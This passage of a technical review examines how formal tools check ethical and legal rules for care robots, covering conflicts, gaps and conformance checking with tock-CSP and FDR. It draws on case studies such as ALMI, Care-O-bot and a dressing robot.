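|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes before the fall, no call yet | Minute 0.5 | Clash | **Clash** |
| 0.5 minutes before the fall, no call yet | Minute 1.5 | Clash | Call between minutes 1 and 1.5 |
| 1 minute after the fall | Minute 3 | Clash | Call between minutes 1 and 3 |
| 2.5 minutes after the fall | Minute 4.5 | Call between minutes 4 and 4.5 | Call between minutes 2.5 and 4.5 |

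The repaired rules still contain a conflict. If the alarm sounds at noon and the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses a call, R2 requires a call by 12:02, but the ban lasts until 12:02:30. Shortening the ban further would not fully remove the conflict, because the user can fall just before R2's deadline. A robot that calls immediately after every smoke alarm would avoid it, but R2 doesn't require an immediate call.

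A better repair would be to add a defeater that lifts the ban if a smoke alarm has sounded in the two minutes before the fall. The ban would still have to be shortened, because the robot reads the measures in a defeater only once, when the fall occurs, and would ignore a later alarm. But with the defeater, any ban shorter than two minutes would be enough. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a runtime safeguard that gives a smoke alarm priority over the lack of assent. That would resolve the conflict in practice, although neither rule states the priority.

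Shortening the ban reduces the user's autonomy, because the robot is then allowed to override a refusal after one minute instead of four. This applies after every fall, whether or not there is a fire.

### The unconscious user

R3's other fault is that its ban also covers an unconscious user. Comparing R3 with other rules would not reveal this, but Calinescu and colleagues show that LEGOS-SLEEC can find it as a case of over-restrictiveness if one of the listed purposes is to call for help when an unresponsive person is on the floor. Their conclusion that the robot can never make such a call is slightly too strong, because the ban ends after four minutes and the robot may then call, though R3 does not require it to. The solver will therefore report the problem only if the purpose has a time limit, such as a call within four minutes.

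Their revised rule, R3', leaves the first line of R3 as it is. The defeater gains a measure called `userResponsive` and the shorter ban:

```
    unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
    then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

| State of the user | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must not call for 1 minute |
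| Does not respond | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes |

The new measure requires the robot to have a new ability. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to check for a response. That takes at least a few seconds, which the rule language doesn't allow for. R3' also has a gap. If the user says no and loses consciousness two minutes later, the robot may call but is not required to, unless its sensors report the user on the floor again as a new event.

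The solver can reveal the gap in R3 only if somebody has thought of an unconscious user. Toronto's ALMI ruleset includes the purpose that the robot must be able to call the emergency services while someone is on the floor. But a scenario in which a conscious user agrees to the call is enough to satisfy that purpose, and Feng and colleagues did not find the ALMI rules over-restrictive.

One of the listed concerns came closer to exposing the fault. It describes a robot that fails to call the emergency services when a person is on the floor, occupied and at high risk. The rules allow this if the person doesn't assent, which covers both deliberate refusal and unconsciousness. The people reviewing the results judged the concern spurious and deleted it. Feng and colleagues attribute such spurious concerns to overly general wording, so a more specific version about a person who can't answer might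 have exposed the fault.

### What the tool found in nine projects

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including two care robots (ALMI and DressAssist), a hospital triage system, a body-sensor network and a drone that looks for tree disease. In each project, one or two people with technical training worked with one to four others from fields such as law, ethics, philosophy and psychology. They wrote 233 rules in total and reviewed them by hand before the tool's developers ran it. They then decided together which of the reported problems were genuine.

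| Genuine problems | All nine projects | ALMI (39 rules) | DressAssist (31 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflicts | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Redundant rules | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 1 | 1 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The participants dismissed six more reports, all about insufficiency, as spurious. The analysis took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

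The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence that the tool is useful, because the participants had missed all of them in their own review. Each conflict depended on the values of only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its project, so a reader would have had to think of the right combination to find it. The 38 cases of insufficiency required more human judgement. For instance, the participants had to decide whether it was harmful to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

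Repairs could change the norms as well as the logic. In 60% of cases the participants added a rule, and in another 23% they refined an existing one. To resolve a conflict over ALMI's fall rule, they had the robot ask before calling for help. If the user doesn't assent, the new rules forbid the robot to contact the emergency services or the caregiver. The old rule didn't cover contacting the caregiver. The new rules still don't specify whether a smoke alarm outweighs the lack of assent.

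The participants found the explanations helpful and said that using the tool earlier would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. They also wanted it to suggest repairs. Their opinions are weak evidence because they all co-authored the paper, though they did not help develop the tool, and the study had no comparison group.

A later version of the tool addresses some of their complaints. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) found in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the original explanations of conflicts listed the value of every measure at every moment, though only a few mattered. The new version leaves out more than 80% of these values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each tried both versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. However, each person used the two versions on different projects, and the doctor resolved the ALMI conflict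 faster with the old version than two others did with the new one. The new explanations helped less with insufficiency. A list of three relevant rules was useful, but a list of nine was little better than reading the whole ruleset.

### Language models as assistants

Both checkers treat the names of events and measures as meaningless labels. Suppose a robot with a low battery must mute its notifications and also send the user a warning. These requirements contradict each other, but a solver treats muting and warning as unrelated events that can both happen. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to suggest the missing relations, such as that two events can't happen together or that one always comes before another. A program removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and the people who had written the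 rules reviewed the rest.

For the same nine projects, the model generated 103 relations, and the reviewers accepted 53. Adding these to the rules revealed 13 new problems: seven redundant rules and six vacuous conflicts. The earlier evaluation had found no vacuous conflicts, partly because it treated related events as independent. The method revealed no new problems for the two care robots. It produced five correct relations for ALMI and no relations for DressAssist. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its high proportion of wrong suggestions is weak evidence about current models.

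The same researchers also asked a lawyer and a doctor to write rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home. The two followed a systematic procedure for finding rules but had to check the results by hand. They produced 57 rules, in which the tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules. It is unsurprising that they missed some problems, because 57 rules make 1,596 pairs to compare. A philosopher and a psychologist who had the full set of tools wrote 26 rules for the same robot and resolved every problem that the tools reported. The difference in results can't be attributed to the tools alone, because different people wrote the two sets and one set was less than half the size of the other. The automated process also took at least twice as long.

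Feng and colleagues recommend resolving conflicts before looking for gaps, because a conflict can hide a gap. The solver searches only scenarios that obey every rule, so it never checks a situation in which the rules conflict. For example, until somebody repairs R2 and R3, the solver can't show what else might go wrong if a user falls and refuses help a minute before a smoke alarm.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain FDR's counterexamples. In the paper's example, one rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall and another forbids the call if the emergency level is low. FDR reports only the fall, the emergency level and a string of tocks. Given this output, the rules and a description of the robot, the language model explains the conflict in plain language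 and suggests two repairs.

The researchers tested the tool on two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had up to 25 minutes to repair four faults planted in a set of rules. With the language model, one group repaired all four faults in the ALMI rules in 12.5 minutes, and the other took 25 minutes to repair all four in the rules for a forest drone. The groups then swapped projects and worked without the model, and each repaired only two faults before time ran out. The difference is encouraging because practice should have helped them in the second task, though tiredness may have contributed to it. Participants also reported that some suggested repairs contained syntax errors.

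A repair can be syntactically correct and remove the conflict but still leave the robot with bad rules. The tool allows the model to suggest deleting a rule, and deleting either of the two fall rules would pass the FDR check. The robot would then have to call emergency support after a minor stumble if the ban were deleted, or could leave a seriously injured person on the floor if the duty to call were deleted.

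## How is a robot's design checked against the rules?

Once the rules are consistent, engineers use a model of the robot's control software to check whether the robot would obey them. Researchers were model checking home robots before the SLEEC language existed, and their results show how much the answer depends on what the model includes.

### The Care-O-bot studies

Care-O-bot is a mobile robot with one arm and a tray. The University of Hertfordshire kept one in a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors, where a database of 31 if-then rules controlled its behaviour. For example, if the tray was raised and empty, the robot lowered it. These rules were the robot's program, unlike SLEEC rules, which are standards that a program has to meet.

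Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, rewrote the 31 rules in Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines. A translator then turned the Brahms model into input for SPIN, a widely used model checker. The model also needed a person for the robot to respond to. This simulated person could watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. SPIN proved four properties:

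- If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person sends the robot to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that the person's medicine is due.

These four properties mainly concern the robot's tasks. The two about instructions overlap with autonomy, since Townsend and colleagues treat the ability to give instructions as a proxy for it. But none of the four covers when the robot should refuse or hold back, and the word "eventually" sets no deadline. The medicine property is also weaker than it sounds, because a robot that registered the time but said nothing would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues took the properties from engineering requirements and expected users to have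 requirements of their own.

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues made the simulated person more realistic, using a sensor log of someone who had lived in the house for more than four days. They increased the possible activities from six to 26 and then let activities overlap. All four properties still held, but the search became much larger. For the kitchen property, SPIN searched 4.5 million states instead of 300,000, which took nearly 15 minutes instead of 10 seconds.

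A different model of the same robot gave a very different result. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues could not prove any of the four properties. Unlike the 2014 model, theirs included the priority of each behaviour and let urgent behaviours interrupt less urgent ones. It also let the sensor readings change at any moment, whereas the 2014 model assumed that the doorbell never rang. In the new model, if a user sends the robot to the kitchen, it may answer the door instead. The behaviour that announces that the fridge is open also deletes any pending request to go to the sofa.

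Neither model included a rule about whether a fridge alarm may cancel a resident's instruction. This is a normative question, and a rule about it would probably need an exception and a time limit, like the SLEEC rules for ALMI.

### From a diagram to a model

To check a design against SLEEC rules, an engineer first draws the control software as state machines in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. A machine for ALMI might have the states `Idle`, `Fetching` and `Responding`, with arrows for the moves between them. Each arrow can have a trigger event, a condition and an action. For example, the arrow from `Fetching` to `Responding` might have the trigger `HumanOnFloor`. The engineer can also specify what the robot does on entering or leaving a state, and can make a move depend on how long the robot has been in a state. For the motors, cameras and speech software, the diagram lists only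 the events and readings they supply and the operations they can carry out.

RoboTool, the software for drawing these diagrams, automatically translates them into tock-CSP. The translation defines every trace the design can produce, and the model checker FDR can search those traces for one that breaks a requirement. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the same process for a vehicle that inspects nuclear sites for radiation. In that project, the engineers wrote the requirements in CSP themselves, which takes expertise. RoboChart has simple commands for standard properties such as freedom from deadlock, but for anything more complex, the engineer must know how the translation names and arranges its processes, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026).

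Few lawyers or ethicists could write such requirements. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built SLEEC-TK, which generates them from SLEEC rules (*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*, 2024). These experts write the rules, and the engineer draws the diagram and chooses which rules to check it against. SLEEC-TK then runs FDR and reports which rules the design passed and which it failed.

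In their demonstration, Getir Yaman and colleagues check a model of ALMI against three rules and check that it is free of deadlock. Without the deadlock check, a model could satisfy the rules simply because it got stuck. If even time can't pass, the model produces no further events and so can't break any more rules.

### A rule as a process

SLEEC-TK turns each rule into a tock-CSP process. For the fall rule R3, the process looks roughly like this, with one tock for each minute:

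```
R3         = Trigger ; Monitoring ; R3

Trigger    = HumanOnFloor → Skip
             □ CallEmergencySupport → Trigger

Monitoring = 0 ◀ (humanAssents?a →
                  if a then 4 ◀ (CallEmergencySupport → Skip)
                  else Wait(4))
```

The first line makes the process wait for the trigger, enforce the response and start again. A semicolon means "followed by", an arrow means "and then", and `Skip` ends the current part.

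In `Trigger`, the square stands for a choice between two events. If the user falls, the process moves to `Monitoring`. If the robot calls support when nobody has fallen, the process keeps waiting, because R3 doesn't restrict calls made for other reasons.

`Monitoring` reads whether the user assents and stores the answer as `a`. The symbol `◀` sets a deadline in tocks, so `0 ◀` makes the process read the answer before any time passes. If the user assents, the call must come within four tocks. Otherwise, `Wait(4)` prevents any call until four tocks have passed.

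The process defines the set of traces that R3 allows. The set includes the trace "fall, assent, two tocks, call" but excludes "fall, no assent, one tock, call".

### The definition of conformance

A design conforms to a rule if the rule allows everything the design can do. Getir Yaman and colleagues define this by comparing traces. In the following version of their definition, D is the model of the design and P(r) is the process for rule r. E(r) contains tock and the events in the rule, and M(r) contains the rule's measures. The expression t ↾ E(r) means the trace t with every event outside E(r) deleted.

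```
D conforms to r if and only if,
for every trace t1 of D ; Stop, there is a trace t2 of P(r) such that:

(1) t1 ↾ E(r) = t2 ↾ E(r)

(2) at each event in these shortened traces,
    every measure in M(r) has the same value in t1 and t2
```

The check ignores events that the rule doesn't mention, such as fetching ingredients. In any history the design could produce, the remaining events must match, in order and timing, a history that the rule allows with the same readings. The process for a rule never finishes, so without `Stop` the check would fault any design that does.

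The published definition doesn't list tock among the events to keep, but according to the explanation beside it, the timing must match. Without the tocks, a call after one minute would look the same as a call after ten.

The check treats measures separately from other events because a rule restricts what the robot does, not how it gets information. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies above a certain temperature. The robot doesn't need a thermometer to obey the rule if it can get the temperature from another source. It might also read the temperature every second, although the process for the rule reads it only once. If measures counted as ordinary events, these extra readings would make a good design fail. The check therefore ignores how often and in what order the design takes its readings.

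The check can't ignore the values, however. Suppose a design calls support immediately after every fall, even when the user says no. Without the readings, its trace is a fall followed by a call, which R3 allows if the user has said yes. Condition (2) rules out this match because it requires the user's answer to be the same in both traces. The design's trace has a "no", and R3 doesn't allow a call immediately after a "no".

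The definition is less clear about a design in which the robot never asks for the user's agreement. Getir Yaman and colleagues allow a rule to use a measure that doesn't appear in the design, but they don't specify what value that measure then has. If any value were allowed, the measure could be set to show that the user had agreed, and a robot that called without asking would pass. An engineer could test for this by checking whether the tool rejects a deliberately bad design that never asks.

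Because the check compares traces, a rule without a deadline constrains the design very little. R1, for example, doesn't limit how long the robot can postpone a mealtime reminder. However long the user has been waiting, the rule allows the robot's history so far, since the reminder could still come. The Care-O-bot properties, by contrast, required the robot to act eventually but set no deadline. Experts who write SLEEC rules can avoid the problem by giving every required response a deadline.

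Engineers can check a design against one rule at a time without missing any violations, even though checking the rules themselves in pairs can miss conflicts between them. A trace that obeys each rule individually obeys all of them together, so engineers can run the checks separately, or at the same time on different computers.

### The late call

The invented ALMI design from Calinescu and colleagues, in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to a fall, fails this check against R3. The counterexample begins at mealtime, and each tock in it stands for one minute. The user isn't busy, so the robot tells them at once that it is time to eat and obeys R1. A minute later, it starts to fetch the ingredients, and the user falls. From that point, the trace runs as follows:

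| Tocks since the fall | What happens | Position under R3 if the user assents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients | The robot has four minutes to call |
| 1 | The robot is still fetching | Three minutes left |
| 2 | The robot is still fetching | Two minutes left |
| 3 | The robot stops fetching | One minute left |
| 4 | The robot has not yet called | Last chance to call |
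| 5 | The user agrees to a call, and the robot calls | **Too late** |

Applying the definition means deleting everything that R3 doesn't mention. That leaves a fall, five tocks and a call, with the user's assent recorded as true. R3's process allows at most four tocks between the fall and the call when the user assents, so it has no matching trace.

Whether the design has broken R3 depends on the user's answer, which the robot doesn't ask for until five minutes after the fall. If the user refused help, no call would be due and the robot would have obeyed R3, even though it had left someone on the floor for five minutes without asking if they wanted help. This is possible because R3 sets a time limit only for the call. An additional rule could require the robot to ask within, say, 30 seconds of a fall.

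The trace also helps the engineers locate the delay. The robot spends three minutes fetching ingredients and then another two before it calls. If it stopped fetching as soon as the user fell, and the remaining steps still took two minutes, it would call after two minutes. But saving one minute anywhere would be enough to pass, because R3 only requires a call within four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues want the team to make sure that abandoning a non-critical task doesn't hold up the response, but a delay fails this check only if it pushes the call past the deadline.

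Model checking can find this fault only if the model includes both the fetching and the time it takes. The Care-O-bot studies show that a proof for one model may not hold for a later model that adds an interruption.

### Rules that the design can't express

The check covers only rules whose events exist in the design, which Getir Yaman and colleagues call relevant rules. Their firefighting drone had nine rules after they removed conflicts and redundancies, but only two were relevant. One of the expert rules, for example, was about spraying water, which the drone in the diagram could not do. The design satisfied one relevant rule and violated the other, because the drone could fly home with a low battery without checking again whether someone was nearby. Running both checks took 14 seconds.

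Leaving out a rule is harmless if its trigger can never occur, but more serious if the trigger can occur and the robot lacks the required response. Suppose a robot can detect a smoke alarm but can't call for help. It is certain to break R2, which requires a call within two minutes, but R2 doesn't count as relevant, so it isn't listed as a failure. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, the team should notice the missing ability while writing the rules, then either add it or give up on the robot. A report that a design passed every check should therefore list any unchecked rules.

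### The number of states

FDR needs a finite range for each number. SLEEC-TK sets a default range, which users can change. A badly chosen range can remove part of a rule from the check. One of the drone rules has an exception for temperatures above 35 degrees. If the range stopped at 35, the exception would never apply, and FDR would find no fault in a design that handled it wrongly.

Wider ranges and longer durations increase the number of states. SLEEC-TK uses one tock for each second, so a four-minute deadline needs a 240-step countdown. The measures can have any combination of values at each step, so ten yes-or-no measures, which have 1,024 combinations, produce about 246,000 states. Adding a temperature with 36 possible values increases this to 8.8 million, not counting the states in the robot's design.

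This growth, known as state explosion, also affects the much simpler task of comparing rules with each other. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made the deadlines in their dressing-robot rules eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours. Checking a design can be harder still, because the computation it needs depends mainly on the size of the design model. FDR can handle models with tocks, but its developers did not optimise it for them.

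The usual remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that doesn't affect the property being checked. If a rule and a design distinguish only between temperatures above and below 35 degrees, two values can replace the whole range. Time can also be measured in larger units. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest making each tock the longest unit that divides evenly into all the time limits, although they had not built this into their tools. For ALMI's sample rules, that unit could be a minute, which would reduce the 8.8 million states to about 147,000.

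A coarse clock makes the proof less exact. With one tock a minute, four tocks can represent anything from just over three minutes to just under five, depending on when the events fall between tocks. A design could therefore pass R3 and still take almost five minutes to call, and a four-minute ban could end after little more than three. A clock that ticks every ten seconds would reduce the error to less than ten seconds but require six times as many steps.

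Dixon and colleagues used abstraction to keep their model of Care-O-bot small. It had about 131,000 reachable states, compared with more than 650,000 in the 2014 model, even though they let the sensors change freely. They ignored delays of up to a minute and represented an hour-long timer in steps of 15 minutes. This was precise enough to show which behaviours could interrupt others, but too coarse to check a four-minute deadline. They also wrote the model by hand, and translating a program by hand can introduce errors.

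Theorem proving is another option. Software helps to derive a property by logical steps instead of searching every state. A proof can cover all temperatures at once, just as a proof in algebra covers all numbers, but an expert often has to guide it. The tools around RoboChart already support theorem proving, and Getir Yaman and colleagues think much of the work could be automatic because software generates the formal descriptions of both the rules and the design. The idea is promising for models too large for FDR, but they had not yet used it to check a robot against SLEEC rules.

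### From the verified model to a program

Calinescu and colleagues point to existing tools that translate a verified RoboChart model into code for a simulator or a real robot. They argue that the guarantees verified for the model then also hold for the finished system.

The Care-O-bot researchers worked in the opposite direction, building a model from an existing program. This let them check a robot that was already in use, but their first model left out priorities and interruptions that affected what the robot did. Generating the program from the model avoids the risk of such omissions, because the program's decisions come from the diagram the engineers verified. The translator must still be correct, and changing the generated code by hand weakens the link to the proof.

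The guarantee also holds only if everything outside the diagram behaves as the model assumes. RoboChart lets an engineer put a deadline on an operation, such as one minute for connecting a call. The proof then covers only traces in which the call connects within a minute, so it doesn't apply if a poor phone signal in the user's home makes the connection take longer.

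## What did the checks find in the dressing-robot study?

Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the whole process to the dressing robot, from having experts write rules to checking the design. They found three conflicts and six redundancies among 21 rules, and the design broke one of the five rules they checked it against. The published rules also have faults that the checks did not report, and the most serious affects a user who falls and needs urgent help.

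### The experts and their rules

The five experts came from ethics, psychology, law and engineering, and none took part as a carer or a user of care. They first wrote their rules separately, then met to negotiate. The researchers encouraged them to imagine abilities that the robot lacked, to see how wide a range of norms the SLEEC language could express. As a result, only six of the experts' 14 rules matched what the robot could do. One of the other eight was about choosing clothes to suit the user's preferences and gender, which the robot could not do.

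The language also required the experts to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times and to put a time limit on every ban. They could not require two events in one response, so a rule for the firefighting drone treats two actions as a single event, `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`.

The researchers testing the tool then added seven synthetic rules to cover more of the language. These made up a third of the 21 rules in the consistency check.

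### Conflicts over names

All three conflicts arose because different experts wrote the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts agreed that the conflicts were genuine and deleted one rule from each pair. These results show that a shared vocabulary is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the tool can find a conflict between, say, privacy and safety.

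In an earlier study, *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) found four conflicts and two redundancies among nine rules for a dressing robot. In one conflict, a rule required the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, while another forbade it to open them if the user was undressed. The later ruleset avoids this conflict by combining the two rules into one with defeaters.

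To deal with the six redundancies in the 2025 study, the experts removed three rules and revised one defeater. Removing three rules for conflicts and three for redundancies should leave 15, but Getir Yaman and colleagues report 16, so they may have counted one deletion twice. Five of the 16 matched the design. The researchers checked all five and printed four:

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Defeaters | Reported result |
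|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dressing starts and the user is underdressed | Complete dressing within 2 minutes | Within 90 seconds below 19 degrees, or 60 seconds below 17 | Passed |
| 2 | The user asks for open curtains | Open them within 60 seconds | Refuse within 30 seconds if the user is underdressed; open within 60 seconds if distress is high | Passed |
| 3 | The user falls | Call support within 1 minute | The user does not assent; there is an emergency | Passed |
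| 4 | Dressing is abandoned | Get the user's agreement to retry within 2 minutes, or otherwise call support | No call is required if the user does not assent | **Failed** |

Rule 1, which is meant to protect the user's well-being, passed the check, but this guarantees less than the rule's wording suggests. In the design, the event `DressingComplete` occurs whenever the robot leaves its dressing state, whether or not the dressing succeeded. A robot that gave up after 50 seconds and left the user half dressed in a cold room would satisfy Rule 1. Rule 4 would then apply, but it allows two minutes to get agreement for a retry and sets no deadline for the call that follows.

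### Why the design failed Rule 4

Two parts of the control software run at the same time. The dressing service starts dressing at the user's request and handles a failed attempt. The monitoring service responds to falls and to requests about the curtains. Either service can start a support call if the user assents, and the design then allows 60 seconds to complete the call.

On its own, the dressing service follows Rule 4's timing. After a failed attempt, it gives the user more than two minutes to agree to another before it considers calling support. The fault appears only if the user also falls. FDR produced this counterexample:

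| Step | Event | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `UserFallen` | The monitoring service detects a fall |
| 2 | `DressingStarted` | The dressing service starts dressing the user |
| 3 | `assentToSupportCalls.true` | The user agrees to a support call |
| 4 | `CallSupport` | The robot starts the call, which it must complete within 60 seconds |
| 5 | `roomTemperature.−2` | The dressing service reads the temperature |
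| 6 | `DressingAbandoned` | Dressing stops, and Rule 4's two-minute wait begins |

The design requires the robot to complete the call within a minute. The model records the completed call as a separate event, `SupportCalled`, which Rule 4 forbids for two minutes. The robot therefore breaks the rule by getting help too soon for a fallen user who has agreed to it.

In ordinary English, Rule 4 would probably not forbid this call. It requires a call if the user has not agreed to a retry within two minutes, but it does not rule out an earlier call for another reason. As a side effect of the York semantics, the rule blocks every support call, including one about a fall, while the user's agreement to a retry is pending.

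The trace is still useful because an engineer who studied either service alone would probably miss the interaction. It also shows that the design can start dressing someone who has just fallen, which none of the four printed rules forbids.

### Would a longer deadline help?

Getir Yaman and colleagues consulted a domain expert, who agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict. They concluded that the design should allow more time. They do not report checking the revised design, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would pass.

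With a longer deadline, the robot can call later, but it can still call early. If it can complete a call 20 seconds after dressing is abandoned under a one-minute deadline, it can do the same under a three-minute deadline. Under the published definition of conformance, one such trace is enough to break Rule 4. To pass, the design would have to delay the call until the two minutes were over.

Holding the call back would then break Rule 3. The researchers describe the one-minute deadline as an extra requirement that the design engineer followed, but Rule 3 as printed contains the same limit. Suppose the user abandons dressing and falls 20 seconds later. The user agrees to a call, and there is no emergency:

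| Time since dressing was abandoned | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The user falls, and a one-minute limit begins | No support call allowed |
| 80 seconds | **The call is due** | **No support call allowed** |
| 120 seconds | The call is 40 seconds late | A call is now allowed |

If the user doesn't agree to another attempt at dressing, no design can satisfy both rules. The two rules also conflict whenever a fall happens less than a minute after dressing is abandoned.

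The consistency check nevertheless found no conflict between Rules 3 and 4. It looks for a deadlock or a state in which only time can pass. At 80 seconds, one event is still possible, because the user could agree to be dressed again. That would end Rule 4's wait and allow the call. This possibility is enough for the rules to pass the check, although the robot cannot make the user agree and someone lying on the floor is unlikely to do so.

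Changing Rule 4 would be better than delaying the call. One option is to use separate events for a call about a fall and a call about a failed dressing. Rule 4 could then delay only the second kind of call, if the design also distinguished between the two.

### Rule 3 in an emergency

Rule 3 has two defeaters, neither with a response of its own:

```
Rule3 when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
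      unless not assentToSupportCalls
      unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule as requiring the user's assent to a call except in an emergency, so in an emergency the robot must call even if the user refuses. Many English readers would probably read the two "unless" clauses the same way, with the emergency as an exception to the exception.

The formal semantics gives the opposite result, because the last defeater takes priority and this one only cancels the duty. The part of Rule 3's tock-CSP process that applies after a fall is roughly:

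```
0 ◀ (assentToSupportCalls?a → 0 ◀ (emergency?e →
      if e then Skip
      else if not a then Skip
      else 60 ◀ (SupportCalled → Skip)))
```

In an emergency, the process reaches `Skip` at once, so the rule requires nothing more and the user's answer makes no difference.

| User assents | Emergency | Rule as explained | Rule as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Must call within 1 minute | Must call within 1 minute |
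| Yes | Yes | Must call within 1 minute | **No duty to call** |
| No | No | Should not call | No duty to call, but may call |
| No | Yes | Must call within 1 minute | **No duty to call** |

The rule as written thus requires a call after a minor fall but not after a serious one, even if the injured user asks for help. The same construction works as intended in another of the experts' rules, which tells the robot which clothes to use "unless medicalEmergency", because the experts would want the robot to drop that duty in an emergency.

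Treating "unless" as a logical "or" would not rescue Rule 3. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that a chain of such clauses can be translated in two ways that are not equivalent. Let p stand for "the robot calls", q for "the user does not assent" and r for "there is an emergency". The translations are:

- p ∨ q ∨ r, which removes the duty to call if the user does not assent or there is an emergency.
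- (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which removes it only if the user does not assent and there is an emergency.

The first gives the same result as the tock-CSP version. The second restores the duty for an injured user who agrees to a call, but not for an unconscious one. The intended rule, p ∨ (q ∧ ¬r), removes the duty only if the user does not assent and there is no emergency.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* deals with the problem by pairing every "unless" with an "in which case", so whoever writes the rule has to state what happens next. Doing this for Rule 3 would have exposed the mistake. The rule's last line should be `unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes`.

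That correction would not address the third row of the table. The researchers label Rule 3 as respecting autonomy, but it never forbids a call. When the user refuses, the rule only stops requiring one, so a robot that called support after every fall, whatever the user said, would still satisfy it. ALMI's fall rule is stronger here because a refusal replaces the duty to call with a temporary ban on calling.

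The design respects a refusal, since the robot calls only if the user assents. But it considers only assent, and in the counterexample it starts the call without reading whether there is an emergency. It would therefore leave an unconscious user without help. The design still passes because it obeys the rule as the researchers wrote it, even though it breaks the rule as they explain it.

Passing the check may guarantee even less, because the conformance definition doesn't fix the value of a measure that the design never reads. If the check can treat `emergency` as true, Rule 3 never requires a call, so a robot that ignored every fall would also pass.

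### The curtains

Rule 2 is Townsend and colleagues' curtain rule with deadlines added, so distress again takes priority over privacy. But in the written description of the design, the robot opens the curtains only if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and otherwise refuses the request.

| Underdressed | Highly distressed | Rule 2 | Design as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open | Open |
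| Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Open | **Refuse** |
| Yes | Yes | Open | **Refuse** |

A design that behaved this way should fail Rule 2, and FDR should easily find the fault by setting distress to high, but Getir Yaman and colleagues report a pass. Either their description doesn't match the model they checked, or something went wrong in the check. A robot that behaved as described would refuse daylight to a fully dressed person who was very upset, for no privacy reason.

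In this design, the robot also opens the curtains after every fall, once it has decided whether to call support. If the user falls halfway through dressing, people outside may be able to see them undressed on the floor. This doesn't break Rule 2, which applies only when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, and none of the other printed rules mentions curtains. The design can therefore pass the privacy rule and still cause a serious loss of privacy.

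### How long the checks took

Checking the dressing robot's design against the four printed rules took 863 seconds (just over 14 minutes) on a server with two processors and two tebibytes of memory. That is about 60 times as long as checking the drone's two rules took, probably because the dressing robot's design has several state machines running in parallel. At the same average time per rule, checking 16 rules would take a little under an hour.

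Comparing the rules with one another became computationally demanding much sooner. The researchers made four sets containing 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules. They skipped unrelated pairs, which left 5, 12, 32 and 49 pairs to check, respectively. The full set of 21 rules has 210 possible pairs. They also made versions of each set with every deadline multiplied by two, four and eight.

| Deadlines | Upper limit on the combined time for conflicts and redundancies |
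|---|---|
| As written | 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
| Twice as long | 5,517 seconds (1 hour 32 minutes) |
| Four times as long | 19,123 seconds (5 hours 19 minutes) |
| Eight times as long, without the 21-rule set | 2,485 seconds (41 minutes) |
| Eight times as long, with the 21-rule set | Redundancy check unfinished after six hours |

The time for finding conflicts grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, while the time for finding redundancies grew exponentially. Redundancy is harder to check because FDR has to compare two processes instead of searching one for a deadlock. Most of the growth came from pairs with more measures and deadlines, which were mainly in the largest set. The complexity of the rules may therefore affect checking time more than their number does.

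These results are less encouraging than an earlier forecast. In 2023, Getir Yaman and colleagues ran 27 checks on their nine dressing rules in under 30 seconds on a laptop, and expected a set of 100 to 200 rules to take no more than tens of minutes. Two years later, 21 rules needed up to 38 minutes on a much larger machine. Half an hour is acceptable for a check that engineers run only during development, but care rules often involve long periods. Multiplying by eight extended Rule 1's two-minute period to only 16 minutes, far short of the two-hour wait after a user refuses an antibiotic.

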